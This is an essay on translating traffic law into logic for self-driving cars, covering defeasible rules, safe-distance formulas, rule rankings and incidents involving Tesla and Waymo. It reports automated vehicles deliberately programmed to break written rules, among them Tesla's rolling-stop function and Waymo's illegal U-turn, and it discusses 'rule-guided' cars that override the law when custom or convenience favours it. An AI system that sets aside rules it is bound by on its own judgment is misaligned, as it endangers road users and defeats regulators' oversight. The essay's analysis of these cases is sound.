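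### When rules conflict

If a police officer signals a driver to stop in the middle of a junction, the driver should stop, even though Article 14 forbids blocking junctions. Article 84 puts the instructions of officials above both signs and rules. The Regulations settle many other conflicts in the same way. Signs take priority over general rules, temporary signs over permanent ones, and traffic lights over signs about giving way. If two speed limits conflict, the lower one applies. The drafters also separated general rules from their exceptions, which makes it easy to apply the legal maxim that a specific rule prevails over a general one.

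They missed at least one conflict. Article 54 requires drivers who are reversing, pulling out or changing lanes to give way to all other traffic, which can contradict the ordinary rules of priority. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court held that Article 54 overrides those rules. A programmer can add that ruling to a formal version of the Regulations, but one writing before 2002 would have had to guess which rule took precedence.

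Article 5 of the Act is a much bigger complication. It forbids behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede traffic. This covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions. It also creates an unstated exception to every specific rule, because the Act outranks the Regulations. For example, a driver coming from the right has priority under Article 15, but may not insist on it when the other car is clearly not going to stop.

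In a logic that handles priorities, Article 5 can be written in one line: if an action would endanger or impede traffic, the driver must not do it, and this rule prevails over all the Regulations. But then no conclusion from the Regulations is final until the program has also checked whether the action would endanger or impede traffic, so applying even the precise articles depends on a vague one. This matters less in ordinary driving, because the Regulations already spell out most of what is dangerous.

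### A lorry behind a solid line

A car comes up behind a lorry that is unloading furniture. A solid line separates the two directions of traffic, and the car cannot pass without crossing it. In German law the line is traffic sign 295, and the written rule is that drivers must not cross or straddle it. As a defeasible rule, this becomes:

```
line:   solid_line  =>  FORBIDDEN to cross
```

The double arrow marks a rule that a higher-priority rule can override. If the program contains nothing else, the car waits until the lorry leaves.

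German drivers do not have to wait that long, but they could not learn this from the sign. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022) collects several attempts to formalise real legal texts. In one of them, a team of lawyers including Borges looked for the unwritten rules attached to sign 295. They read 173 court decisions and found 35 that laid down some rule about the line. Three to five lawyers examined each relevant passage, rewrote it as an if-then sentence and discussed any differences. They accepted a rule only if a highest court or at least two other courts had stated it and no court had contradicted it. This expanded the two written rules to 16 by one count in the paper and 21 by another.

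The most important additions were exceptions. In 1960 the higher regional court in Hamm accepted that drivers may cross the line to pass a parked vehicle, or one that has stopped for more than a short time, provided that they endanger nobody. With this exception, and a rule about police officers for good measure, the program becomes:

```
line:      solid_line                     =>  FORBIDDEN to cross
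obstacle:  standing_vehicle & no_danger   =>  PERMITTED to cross
officer:   officer_says_wait              =>  FORBIDDEN to cross

priority:  officer > obstacle > line
```

If the car's sensors detect a standing lorry and an empty road, the program infers that the car may cross. If a motorcycle then appears, the program withdraws that conclusion. Defeasible logics allow this, whereas in ordinary logic adding facts never removes a conclusion. Researchers have understood defeasible logics well for decades.

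An engineer can also convert the priorities into explicit exceptions, so that the line rule becomes "if there is a solid line and no exception applies, the driver must not cross", followed by a list of exceptions. This form makes it easier to trace a car's behaviour to a particular rule, but it works only if the list is complete. Someone working from the official text of sign 295 would have left out the obstacle exception.

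Even the small program above requires decisions that the court did not have to make. Many logic programs treat "no danger" as true whenever they cannot prove danger. A car stopped just before a bend would see no oncoming traffic, fail to prove danger, and cross without knowing whether the road was clear. The programmer can instead require positive evidence that the road is clear, but then the car will sometimes wait where a human driver would go. The programmer must also decide how many seconds a vehicle has to be stopped before it counts as a `standing_vehicle`.

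The German courts also found in the solid line a rule about what drivers may expect from each other. The Federal Supreme Court decided in 1987 that if the road is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line, a driver may rely on not being overtaken. A program that represented the line only as a prohibition on crossing would omit this rule.

Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance*, considered the same situation in France. They knew of no legal exception that covered it, but thought that no one would blame a driver for crossing carefully after a reasonable wait. They wrote a rule that moves an automated vehicle into the opposite lane if it has stopped behind another vehicle and waited long enough, and the opposite lane is clear. The program represents "long enough" by giving the car an emotion, either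 "Relaxed" or "Nervous". The car stayed behind the lorry when "Relaxed" and crossed when "Nervous".

The rule is more limited than the demonstration suggests. Morignot and Nashashibi entered the emotion by hand and left the link to elapsed time for later. They also listed the clear lanes and the illegal moves by hand, partly because their formal language could not express "there is no vehicle on this lane". More seriously, the rule does not distinguish an unloading lorry from the last car in a queue at a red light, so a car marked as nervous in that queue would pull out into the opposite lane. A companion rule lets the car get past along the pavement without requiring the pavement to be clear. The German exception avoids the red-light mistake because it requires the vehicle ahead to have parked or stopped for more than a short time, although a program that only counted seconds might still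 make the same mistake at a long red light.

The German exception makes crossing the line lawful, whereas in the French program the car crosses even though doing so remains illegal. It would therefore be wrong to encode the French rule as a permission that defeats the line rule.

More recent work keeps the basic approach. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a system by Manas and Paschke in which a base rule forbids crossing a solid line and a separate layer permits crossing it to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". The system can record that a car crossed the line and that an exception justified it, but someone still has to define "caution".

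### How far two attempts got

In the same workshop proceedings, Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center describe working with a law firm and industrial partners to formalise the parts of the German road traffic regulations that matter on motorways. They found more than 160 relevant rules and formalised 111 of them at least partly. Most of the rest were definitions, which they covered elsewhere in the system. The 111 rules needed over 600 terms. The team treated about half of these, such as "vehicle", as things that a car's sensors could observe, and tried to define the others. They failed to fully define nearly 60 of those, about half of which were vague legal concepts. As a result, they completely formalised only 62 per cent of the 111 rules, or about 69.

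One of the incomplete rules is the German requirement that drivers keep a distance generally large enough for them to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Because "generally" allows exceptions, the team wrote two versions of the rule, one to detect definite compliance and another to detect definite violation. In their example, vehicles in a convoy are exempt from both versions, and the test for violation applies only above 10 m/s. A car outside a convoy that follows too closely at 5 m/s is therefore classed as neither compliant nor in violation. The program can leave this case to a lawyer instead of giving a precise answer that the law does not support.

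The 62 per cent is a share of rules, not of situations on the road, and it depends on the team's assumption that sensors can observe the basic terms. The team tested 26 rules in simulation, using handmade programs to detect violations. They also noticed that lawyers and engineers can use the same word differently. For example, lawyers may mean "vehicle" to include rail vehicles, but a vision system trained only on vehicles with wheels on the road may leave too little distance behind one. In their experience, the system's reading could not match the legal reading perfectly.

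Bhuiyan and colleagues, also in the proceedings, formalised the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Under Rule 140, a driver must not overtake unless he has a clear view of approaching traffic and can safely overtake. Like the solid-line program, their version has a general prohibition and an exception that defeats it. But they represent "can safely overtake" as a single symbol, `driver_CanSafelyOvertake_vehicle`, which is either true or false. The logic correctly derives what follows from that value, but another part of the system has to determine it.

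Bhuiyan and colleagues tested the whole system on 40 overtaking manoeuvres, five in each of eight traffic scenarios. Two of each five were clearly legal or clearly illegal, and the other three were close to the program's threshold. Drivers and experts then judged the same manoeuvres. They agreed with the program 84 per cent of the time on the clear cases and 59 per cent on the borderline ones. The researchers reasonably took the lower figure as a sign that the borderline cases really were borderline. But the program still gave a definite verdict in those cases, where people were divided almost evenly. Even in the cases designed to be obvious, about one judgment in six disagreed with the program, which is a lot for a rule that drivers apply every day. The test also measured agreement with people's judgments rather than with the law, and the researchers acknowledged that only a court can interpret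 the law authoritatively.

### Calculating a safe distance

A vague term can sometimes become a formula. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of such formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its best-known part defines the smallest safe gap between two cars in the same lane. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car may accelerate until it responds, and then brakes at no less than some minimum rate. The gap must be large enough to prevent a collision even so:

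gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

The rear car's speed is v and the front car's is w. During the response time ρ, the rear car accelerates at no more than a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose that both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. The rear car takes 1 second to respond and may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The calculation goes as follows:

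1. The front car stops after 30² / (2 × 8) = 56.25 metres.
2. During its response time, the rear car covers 30 + 1 = 31 metres and reaches 32 m/s.
3. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 32² / (2 × 4) = 128 metres, which makes 159 metres in all.
4. The required gap is 159 − 56.25 = 102.75, or about 103 metres.

If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the third step gives about 85 metres rather than 128, and the required gap falls to about 60 metres.

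The algebra is correct in both cases, so an engineer has to choose the braking rate on other grounds. A good car on a dry road can brake harder than 6 m/s², but assuming a lower rate allows for worn tyres, rain and passengers who dislike hard braking. A lower rate also requires longer gaps, so the road can carry fewer cars. If cars are 5 metres long and keep exactly the required gap, one lane carries about 1,000 cars an hour at a gap of 103 metres and about 1,660 at 60 metres. A statute that only requires a "safe" gap does not specify how to weigh a lower risk of collision against longer queues, so someone has to make that judgement.

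Existing rules of thumb imply a braking rate without stating it. As Manas and colleagues report, researchers who formalised the German requirement of sufficient distance used court interpretations and the customary rule that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 108 km/h this gives 54 metres. With the other figures above, the formula gives the same distance if the rear car brakes at about 6.5 m/s². The common two-second rule gives 60 metres, which corresponds to braking at 6 m/s². Engineers who assumed 4 m/s² would make their cars keep nearly twice the distance that ordinary advice recommends. That might be wise, but neither the statute nor the formula requires it.

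### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

A speed limit seems like the easiest kind of rule to formalise, since it is already a number. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They used a sensor to record a car's speed during a real commute of about an hour, then gave the data and the speed limits to 52 programmers. Working separately, each programmer wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets. One group was told to follow the letter of the law, another was told to follow its intent, and a third received a detailed software specification that had passed a legal review.

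The number of tickets for the same drive ranged from zero to a separate ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Programmers who worked from the specification also differed from each other, but less.

Such a spread could arise from different interpretations of the same speed limit. A car might stay slightly over the limit for ten minutes while a sensor records its speed every second. One programmer counts a single offence and issues 1 ticket. Another counts each reading as an offence and issues 600. A third allows a small tolerance, as police officers often do, and issues none. If the car dips below the limit for two seconds halfway through, the first programmer also has to decide whether to count two offences. The statute gives the limit but usually leaves these questions to officers and courts, who have seldom had to answer them for second-by-second data.

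The experiment shows that a precise number in a law does not make the whole law precise. It is weaker evidence that automated vehicles will have trouble with speed limits. The programmers had no legal training, and a body that wanted uniform tickets could issue one program to everybody. More importantly, their programs had to enforce the law, which is harder than obeying it. An engineer can often avoid a vague boundary by keeping the car well to one side of it. For example, a car that never exceeds the limit doesn't have to know how many offences a ten-minute violation would count as.

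### A car that drove too slowly

That strategy has its own limit, as Google found in Mountain View, California, in November 2015. The company had capped the speed of its small self-driving prototypes at 25 mph for safety. A police officer noticed traffic queuing behind one that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, and pulled it over but did not issue a ticket. Besides setting speed limits, California law forbids driving so slowly as to impede "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", unless the low speed is necessary for safety or to comply with the law.

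The text of this rule doesn't give a minimum speed, because the minimum depends on how other people are driving. In the side-of-the-road game, the best action likewise depended on the share of drivers who kept right. A program can estimate the normal speed by measuring the speed of nearby cars, but the speed must also be "reasonable". If everyone else is doing 42 mph in the same zone, their speed is normal but unlawful, and the car should not match it. The Dutch ban on impeding traffic, in Article 5, would also apply to the slow car.

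Researchers have begun to take such thresholds from data. Manas and colleagues describe a project that examined hundreds of lane changes by human drivers to find how far a car typically has to drift sideways before it interferes with others. Another project allows speeds up to 5 per cent over the limit, to match real enforcement. These methods produce usable numbers and suit rules about normal traffic, but they are less suitable for rules about safe traffic, because a common habit can still be dangerous.

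Law thus constrains a car from both sides, and the car's engineers also have to get the passengers to their destination. Some writers on AI and law conclude that an automated vehicle should be rule-guided instead of rule-governed. Legal rules alone would determine what a rule-governed vehicle may do, whereas a rule-guided vehicle would also take account of social conventions, common sense and the purpose of the journey, which sometimes override the legal rules. For example, it might keep up with a queue of cars that are all slightly over the limit. It might also change lanes illegally to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming, as Morignot and Nashashibi wanted their car to do. A rule-guided vehicle still needs an account of what the law requires, if only to detect when it is departing from it.

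### Three ways to build a lawful car

Regimentation means designing a system so that it cannot do what the law forbids. Engineers write a formal model of lawful behaviour and check the design against it before the car goes on the road. The car itself does not reason about law. This gives the strongest guarantee and suits simple machines, but the engineers must foresee the situations the car will meet. A car that could never cross a solid line would be stuck behind the lorry. To give it the obstacle exception, the engineers would have to predict and check every combination of standing vehicles and oncoming traffic that might affect the decision.

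Alternatively, the car can carry the rules and work out what is lawful as it drives. Existing logics can represent the structure of the Dutch traffic code, including its exceptions and priorities. But the car cannot use them to determine whether an action is dangerous, or to find an exception that nobody has entered. Lawyers deal with such questions by comparing cases, and researchers have written programs that do this too. The best-known, HYPO, produces arguments for both sides of a dispute, but a car is not in a dispute and needs an answer immediately. Dutch decisions on traffic accidents also vary a great deal and yield few general rules, so the car would have little to work from.

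Training is the third possibility, and by 2016 it was already central to Google's project. The company reported that it gave its cars basic abilities and then a lot of practice, instead of teaching them to handle very specific things. Training can produce suitable behaviour in situations that no rule describes well, but it doesn't guarantee such behaviour, so engineers have to test the result. A trained system's choices are hard to explain, but this matters less here than it would in a courtroom, where a judge has to give reasons. A car mainly has to drive lawfully, and after an accident investigators may be able to manage with its logs.

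All of these designs still require the law to be formalised. Even with a trained car, testers must be able to tell which of its actions were violations. They cannot check the articles one at a time, because an action that breaks one rule may be lawful under another with higher priority, so they need a model of how the rules fit together.

The open terms are easier to handle than they seem, because a car needs only a policy that complies with the law, not a full account of what the law means. For example, a car could comply with "keep right as much as possible" by following an agreed standard for the distance from the edge of the road in various conditions. Manufacturers and public authorities could write such standards together, perhaps with help from insurers, who already have guidelines for settling claims between themselves. This seems the most promising approach for terms like those in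 the table, but it is less promising for Article 5, because a standard for avoiding all danger would be almost as long as a complete guide to driving.

### Ranking the rules

Designers of a car that weighs law against other considerations have to decide which takes priority. Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed doing this with "rulebooks" in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives a planned trajectory a score of 0 if the trajectory respects the rule, and a higher score the more serious the violation. The rules also have an order of priority. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranking rule on which it does better. In Manas and colleagues' summary of the scheme, ethical rules such as not harming pedestrians rank above traffic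 law, and local conventions such as taking turns where two lanes merge rank below it.

The lorry example shows the uses and limits of a ranking. Suppose the lorry will stay for ten minutes, nothing is coming the other way, and crossing the line takes ten seconds.

| Rule | Score if the car waits | Score if the car crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Do not cross a solid line | 0 | 1 |
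| Avoid delay (seconds) | 600 | 10 |

If the rule against crossing the line ranks above avoiding delay, the car waits, even if the lorry will be there for a week, because no amount of delay outweighs a higher-ranking rule. If avoiding delay ranks higher, the car crosses the line, even to save one second. Drivers follow neither policy, and German law contains neither.

The designer can repair this by counting only the delay beyond, say, two minutes, and ranking that excess above the rule against crossing the line. The car then waits if it expects the lorry to leave within two minutes, and otherwise crosses. But the two-minute limit comes from the designer, not from the ranking or the law. It plays the same role as the French car's nervousness and the German court's "short time". A rulebook makes such choices visible, which helps when an investigator asks why a car crossed a line, but the designer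 still has to make them. The rules may also need to be ranked differently in another country.

### Where the work stands

Manas and colleagues reviewed the field in October 2025 and found many formal languages to choose from. Temporal logics, which add notions like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, are popular because many traffic rules concern the order of events. For example, a car facing a red light must eventually stop, and before it reaches the junction. Some temporal logics also measure how well a car complies. If the law requires a gap of 54 metres and the car keeps 50, the result is −4 rather than just "violation". Other researchers have used proof assistants, programs that check each step of a mathematical proof, to verify the software that monitors safe distances. Such a proof rules out errors in the software if its assumptions hold, but these still include figures like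 the braking rate.

Methods for formalising traffic rules have improved faster than the share of traffic law they cover. Most of the projects in the survey deal with only part of a code, such as motorway driving or simple traffic lights. Manas and colleagues call it a daunting task to encode even one country's full traffic code and keep it up to date. One recent shortcut is to store the legal text in a database and have a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, interpret the relevant passages as the car drives. This could cover a whole code quickly, and engineers could adapt the system to another country by replacing the text. But the language model may invent a rule or misread an exception, and the survey found no way to guarantee a correct reading. The survey describes a restricted form of English as a safer choice, because legal experts can write rules in it and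 a program can translate them into logic predictably.

Logical English is a language of this type. Its sentences look like slightly stiff English, and a computer translates them into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, used it to write the British Highway Code's rules on junctions, numbered 170 to 183, and tested them on simulated cars and ambulances. They want people and machines to use the same text. Rules with the word "must" rest on statutes and were the natural place to start. Many others use phrases such as "take extra care", and Sartor and colleagues expect that some of these will need more rules to supply the common sense that human readers bring. They assumed that the cars' sensors were always right.

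Their system separates breaking a rule from deserving a penalty. A simulated roadside monitor detects only a vehicle's position and speed and the colour of the light. If a vehicle enters the junction on red, the monitor records a potential violation. Another program, the validator, then checks whether the vehicle had permission. The violation is mitigated for an ambulance, which has permission, but punishable for an ordinary car.

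The same division would work for the car behind the lorry. A camera could record that the car crossed a solid line, and a program could check for an exception. But the German exception depends on whether the lorry had parked or only paused, and whether the crossing endangered anyone. The camera could not establish either from the car's position.

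## What do drivers go by that the law does not say?

German drivers who cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry do so because other drivers do and nobody objects. Few have read the 1960 judgment that allows it. Much of driving rests on unwritten practices like this. Some settle what the law leaves open, some go against a written rule, and some stretch a rule by an amount that the police tolerate. Manufacturers need to tell these apart, because a car that copies drivers in breaking a rule may have to be recalled, while copying them to fill a gap in the law is not wrong.

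### Gaps, breaches and tolerated excess

British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone else go first. The law determines who has priority but provides no signal for giving it up. The Highway Code, however, tells drivers to flash only to show that they are there, and never to assume that another driver's flash is an invitation to go. In some other countries, a flash means almost the opposite, that the driver is coming through and expects others to wait. In the Netherlands, Article 28 allows light signals only to avert danger, so a driver who flashes out of courtesy breaks the law.

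Sutherland (2014), in *Will self-driving cars know what to do in the middle lane?*, gives a simpler example from the pavement. Two people walking towards each other have to choose a side, and no law governs the choice. He reports that people in Britain tend to step to the right, and people in some other places to the left. The researcher Mehdi Moussaïd, whom he cites, explains that people who have just avoided each other successfully are likely to choose the same side next time, until a local habit forms. This closely resembles Lewis's account of precedent.

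Sutherland's main example is less convincing. He argues that there should be no rule for using a motorway's middle lane, because drivers' instincts may work better than anything they could write down. But the Highway Code does have a rule, which is to return to the left-hand lane after overtaking. He also observes that practice varies with traffic density, and an engineer could start from that. For example, a car could keep left when the road is quiet and use the middle lane more as it fills.

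In Pittsburgh, the first driver waiting to turn left often goes as soon as the light turns green, while oncoming drivers hold back, although Pennsylvania law requires the turning driver to give way. The "Pittsburgh left" is useful on streets with one lane each way, where a single car waiting to turn holds up everyone behind it. Californians also break a written rule when they slow down at a stop sign without stopping, a habit common enough to have a name, the California stop.

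The Pittsburgh left fits Lewis's definition of a convention much better than the California stop does. The turning driver relies on the oncoming driver to wait, and has to be nearly certain of that before he goes, as at the unmarked junction. A driver who rolls through an empty junction relies on nobody, and would save the same second even if everyone else came to a full stop.

A self-driving car that always stops fully at stop signs may annoy the driver behind. But if its engineers have left out the Pittsburgh left, it may pull away on green into the path of a left-turning driver who expects it to wait. The car has to anticipate this turn even though it never has to make it.

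Slight speeding is the clearest example of a tolerated breach of the law. Guidance to police forces in England and Wales suggests penalising drivers only once they exceed the limit by 10 per cent plus 2 mph, which means 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Officers may still enforce the 30 mph limit itself. Keeping up with the surrounding traffic is partly coordination, because it reduces overtaking, and partly haste.

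Manufacturers have made different choices about speed. In The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024), Volvo's head of product strategy promised that the company's autonomous cars would be designed to stay within speed limits. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* reports that videos showed Tesla's driverless taxis exceeding the posted limit when they launched in Austin, Texas, in June 2025.

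The tolerance has unwritten limits too. Few people mind a car doing 34 mph in a 30 mph zone at noon on a Sunday, but many would mind a car going 4 mph over the limit outside a school as the children leave. In September 2026 a petitioner asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and its supporting evidence is three video links. NHTSA opened a file in October to decide whether to investigate, and the decision is due in January 2027, according to UA.News.

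### What the cameras recorded

Barry Brown, a professor of human-computer interaction, has studied how automated cars behave among other road users. With Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, he analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed from the back seat. Inside Autonomous Vehicles identifies the cars as Teslas and Waymos. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

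The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, where there is no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down. The two adults wave it on, but it stops next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. Then the family starts to cross, the car starts to move, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and apologises for the car.

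Pedestrians usually take a car slowing near them as an offer to let them cross, and the parents waved to decline. When the car stopped anyway, they reasonably concluded that it was waiting for them. In most American states, pedestrians who cross between junctions have to give way to vehicles, so the car could legally have driven on, and the family had waved it through. Brown says that the car did not understand the signals. This is likely, but a video taken from the back seat can't show why the car set off when it did. The software may, for instance, have classed the family as not going to cross because they had stood still for 11 seconds.

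*Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes research that identified five basic elements drivers use to communicate through movement: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers combine these to make and accept offers, ask for something or show urgency. For example, a driver who slows early and stops, leaving a long gap before a side road, is offering that gap to the car waiting there. A driver who brakes late and stops across the mouth of the side road is not offering anything. A program that represents yielding only as "speed = 0" would miss the difference, because both drivers end up stationary.

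Movement matters even more when a car has no driver. Human drivers can also nod or wave, but *Naturalistic yielding behavior of drivers at an unsignalized intersection* (2023) points out that other road users can interact with a driverless car only through movement, distance and timing.

Four-way stops, where every driver must stop and then take turns, have long caused trouble for self-driving cars. In a 2009 test, one of Google's cars could not get through one because it was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely and they kept creeping forward. A reader commenting on the blog post *Some places have driving so chaotic that robots face a challenge* says that drivers inch out to assert their turn, and that Waymo learned this early on. Manas and colleagues warn that creeping into the junction too early can itself be a violation, but they also think a car that never creeps forward might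 wait forever.

Brown reports that the cars' most common response to an unusual situation was to stop in the road. They stopped even when another driver was slow to enter a four-way stop or when a traffic cone was slightly out of place. The footage can't show how often this happens per mile, because enthusiasts choose what to film and upload. It is also several years old.

Brown argues more broadly from these failures that developers assume the number of unusual situations is finite, whereas the real world will always produce new ones. That may be true, but developers meet slow drivers at four-way stops every day, so they can collect examples and test changes. Brown also exaggerates when he writes that driverless cars cannot use gestures, the horn or a glance, since a car can sound a horn. His own work on movement suggests a way for a car to make an offer without a face or hands.

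### Seven conditions for a rolling stop

Tesla wrote the California stop into its software. In October 2020 it released a "rolling stop" function to a limited group of customers who were testing Full Self-Driving. Despite its name, this system requires a driver to supervise it at all times. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) gives the conditions under which a car would go through a junction without stopping:

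1. The driver had enabled the function.
2. The junction was an all-way stop, with a stop sign on every approach.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

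If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely. Motor Authority adds that the driver had to choose the "Assertive" driving mode instead of "Chill" or "Average".

Tesla stated this custom in seven lines, though many drivers follow it without ever having put it into words. Judging what is "relevant" and "sufficient" can be difficult for the car's cameras and software, but the car would need most of the same information to set off safely after a full stop. Tesla's version is stricter than the custom, since few people check the speed limit on the other road before they roll through.

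Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, and then agreed to a recall. It disabled the function in up to 53,822 cars through a software update. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that there were "no safety issues" because the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear. According to the recall report, entering the junction without a full stop may increase the risk of a collision, but nobody complained that Tesla had misunderstood what drivers customarily do.

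Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths linked to the rolling-stop function in the fifteen months that it was available. This is only weak evidence that it was safe, because the first release went to a small group and a human driver was supervising every car. But the function offered little benefit to justify any added risk. A car that approaches at 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s), brakes to a stop at 2 m/s² and accelerates again at the same rate takes 2.5 seconds to cover about 3 metres. Rolling through at a constant speed takes 1.25 seconds, so the custom saves little more than a second, plus the length of any pause at the line.

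A year later Tesla issued a much larger recall, of 362,758 cars. Fortune (2023) quotes NHTSA's concern that the system might go straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane, enter an intersection on a yellow light, or fail to stop completely at stop signs. So incomplete stops were a problem again after Tesla had promised to remove the function that permitted them. The notice also mentions that the system might not respond adequately to changing speed limits.

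### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries in all. Six crash reports describe a Tesla entering a junction against a red light, in at least some cases after it appeared to have stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Other reports describe cars that entered opposing lanes, crossed double yellow lines while going straight, or tried to turn into a road despite wrong-way signs.

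Most of these are poor examples of a conflict between law and custom. American drivers do not generally stop at a red light and then drive straight on while it is still red, and they do not expect to meet an oncoming car in their lane. A fault in reading signals, signs or lane markings would explain many of the reports at least as well, although NHTSA had not established the cause. It is also investigating whether the system gave drivers enough warning to intervene, a question unrelated to custom.

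Complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*. Ott reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that NHTSA later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer. UA.News mentioned the inquiry in October 2026 but reported no outcome. A separate NHTSA investigation of the same driving system, which has been upgraded to an engineering analysis, concerns poor visibility.

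### Waymo stops waiting

Waymo's cars used to have a reputation for caution. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) recalls that a Waymo reaching a stop sign at the same time as another car would let the other car go first. One regular passenger was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now finds that Waymos get through the city centre at least as well as a human taxi driver.

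Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because passive cars disrupt traffic and Waymo wanted to expand in a busy city. His example was a delivery truck stopped beside a double yellow line. A driver should not cross the line, but should not obstruct traffic either. A human would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too. Ludwick presents this as a conflict between two written rules, which custom helps to resolve.

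Other incidents in the article are harder to defend in this way. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. The turn wasn't needed to keep traffic moving. A pedestrian in San Francisco described a Waymo that started to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. Another resident had heard from a friend that a Waymo made a rolling "California stop", although the company says its cars are designed to stop fully. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo moved off together with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. Bindley treats this as queue-jumping, but it may have been sensible, because a second car going the same way delays nobody if the first is already blocking the cross traffic.

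These anecdotes don't show how often Waymos break the law. Waymo reported that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers over 100 million miles. This is the company's own comparison. It combines cautious and assertive driving, so it doesn't show whether the change made the cars safer or more dangerous.

The officers in San Bruno stopped the car but could not issue a ticket, because California law provided no way to cite a car without a driver. Since July 2026, a new law has allowed police in California to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. A company that programs its cars to follow a custom instead of the law can now expect a record of each violation an officer sees.

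### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and the company suspended its service until the next day. California law requires drivers to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and Waymo had designed its cars to do that. Many people nevertheless saw the incident as a machine's failure to cope without formal rules.

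According to Waymo's statement in *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. However, the cars sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation, a procedure Waymo set up during its early deployment, and the power cut led to so many requests at once that the answers were delayed.

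A delay of this kind can grow. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's staff can answer 50 requests a minute and the cars send 60. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another six minutes. Meanwhile, the stationary cars block other vehicles and may cause further requests. Human drivers don't have this problem because each decides for himself when to go, though some decide badly.

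GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of documents obtained by the American magazine Fast Company, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day. People had to move about 60 of the cars by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone to it. These figures can't be combined with the 7,000 successful crossings to give a failure rate, because a car that stopped for two minutes may still have crossed successfully.

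Convention may still have played a part. An all-way stop works only if drivers take turns, and at a crowded junction with several lanes they have to watch each other to work out whose turn it is. In *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, Jacobs describes clips of several Waymos at one junction, none of which would proceed. The backlog began with a difficulty over convention if the cars asked for confirmation because they could not tell whose turn it was, but not if they asked only because a signal was dark. Waymo's statement does not make clear which happened, though it does show that a shortage of remote staff made the problem much worse.

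Waymo's fleet and the number of complaints about it both grew in 2026. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, which found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while creating new problems for emergency services, pedestrians and cyclists. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that dozens of the cars got stuck after a fireworks display in San Francisco on 4 July, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed. According to GSMinfo, the mayor's office now considers the cars reliable in ordinary conditions but not in unusual ones, and uses virtual boundaries to keep them away from large events.

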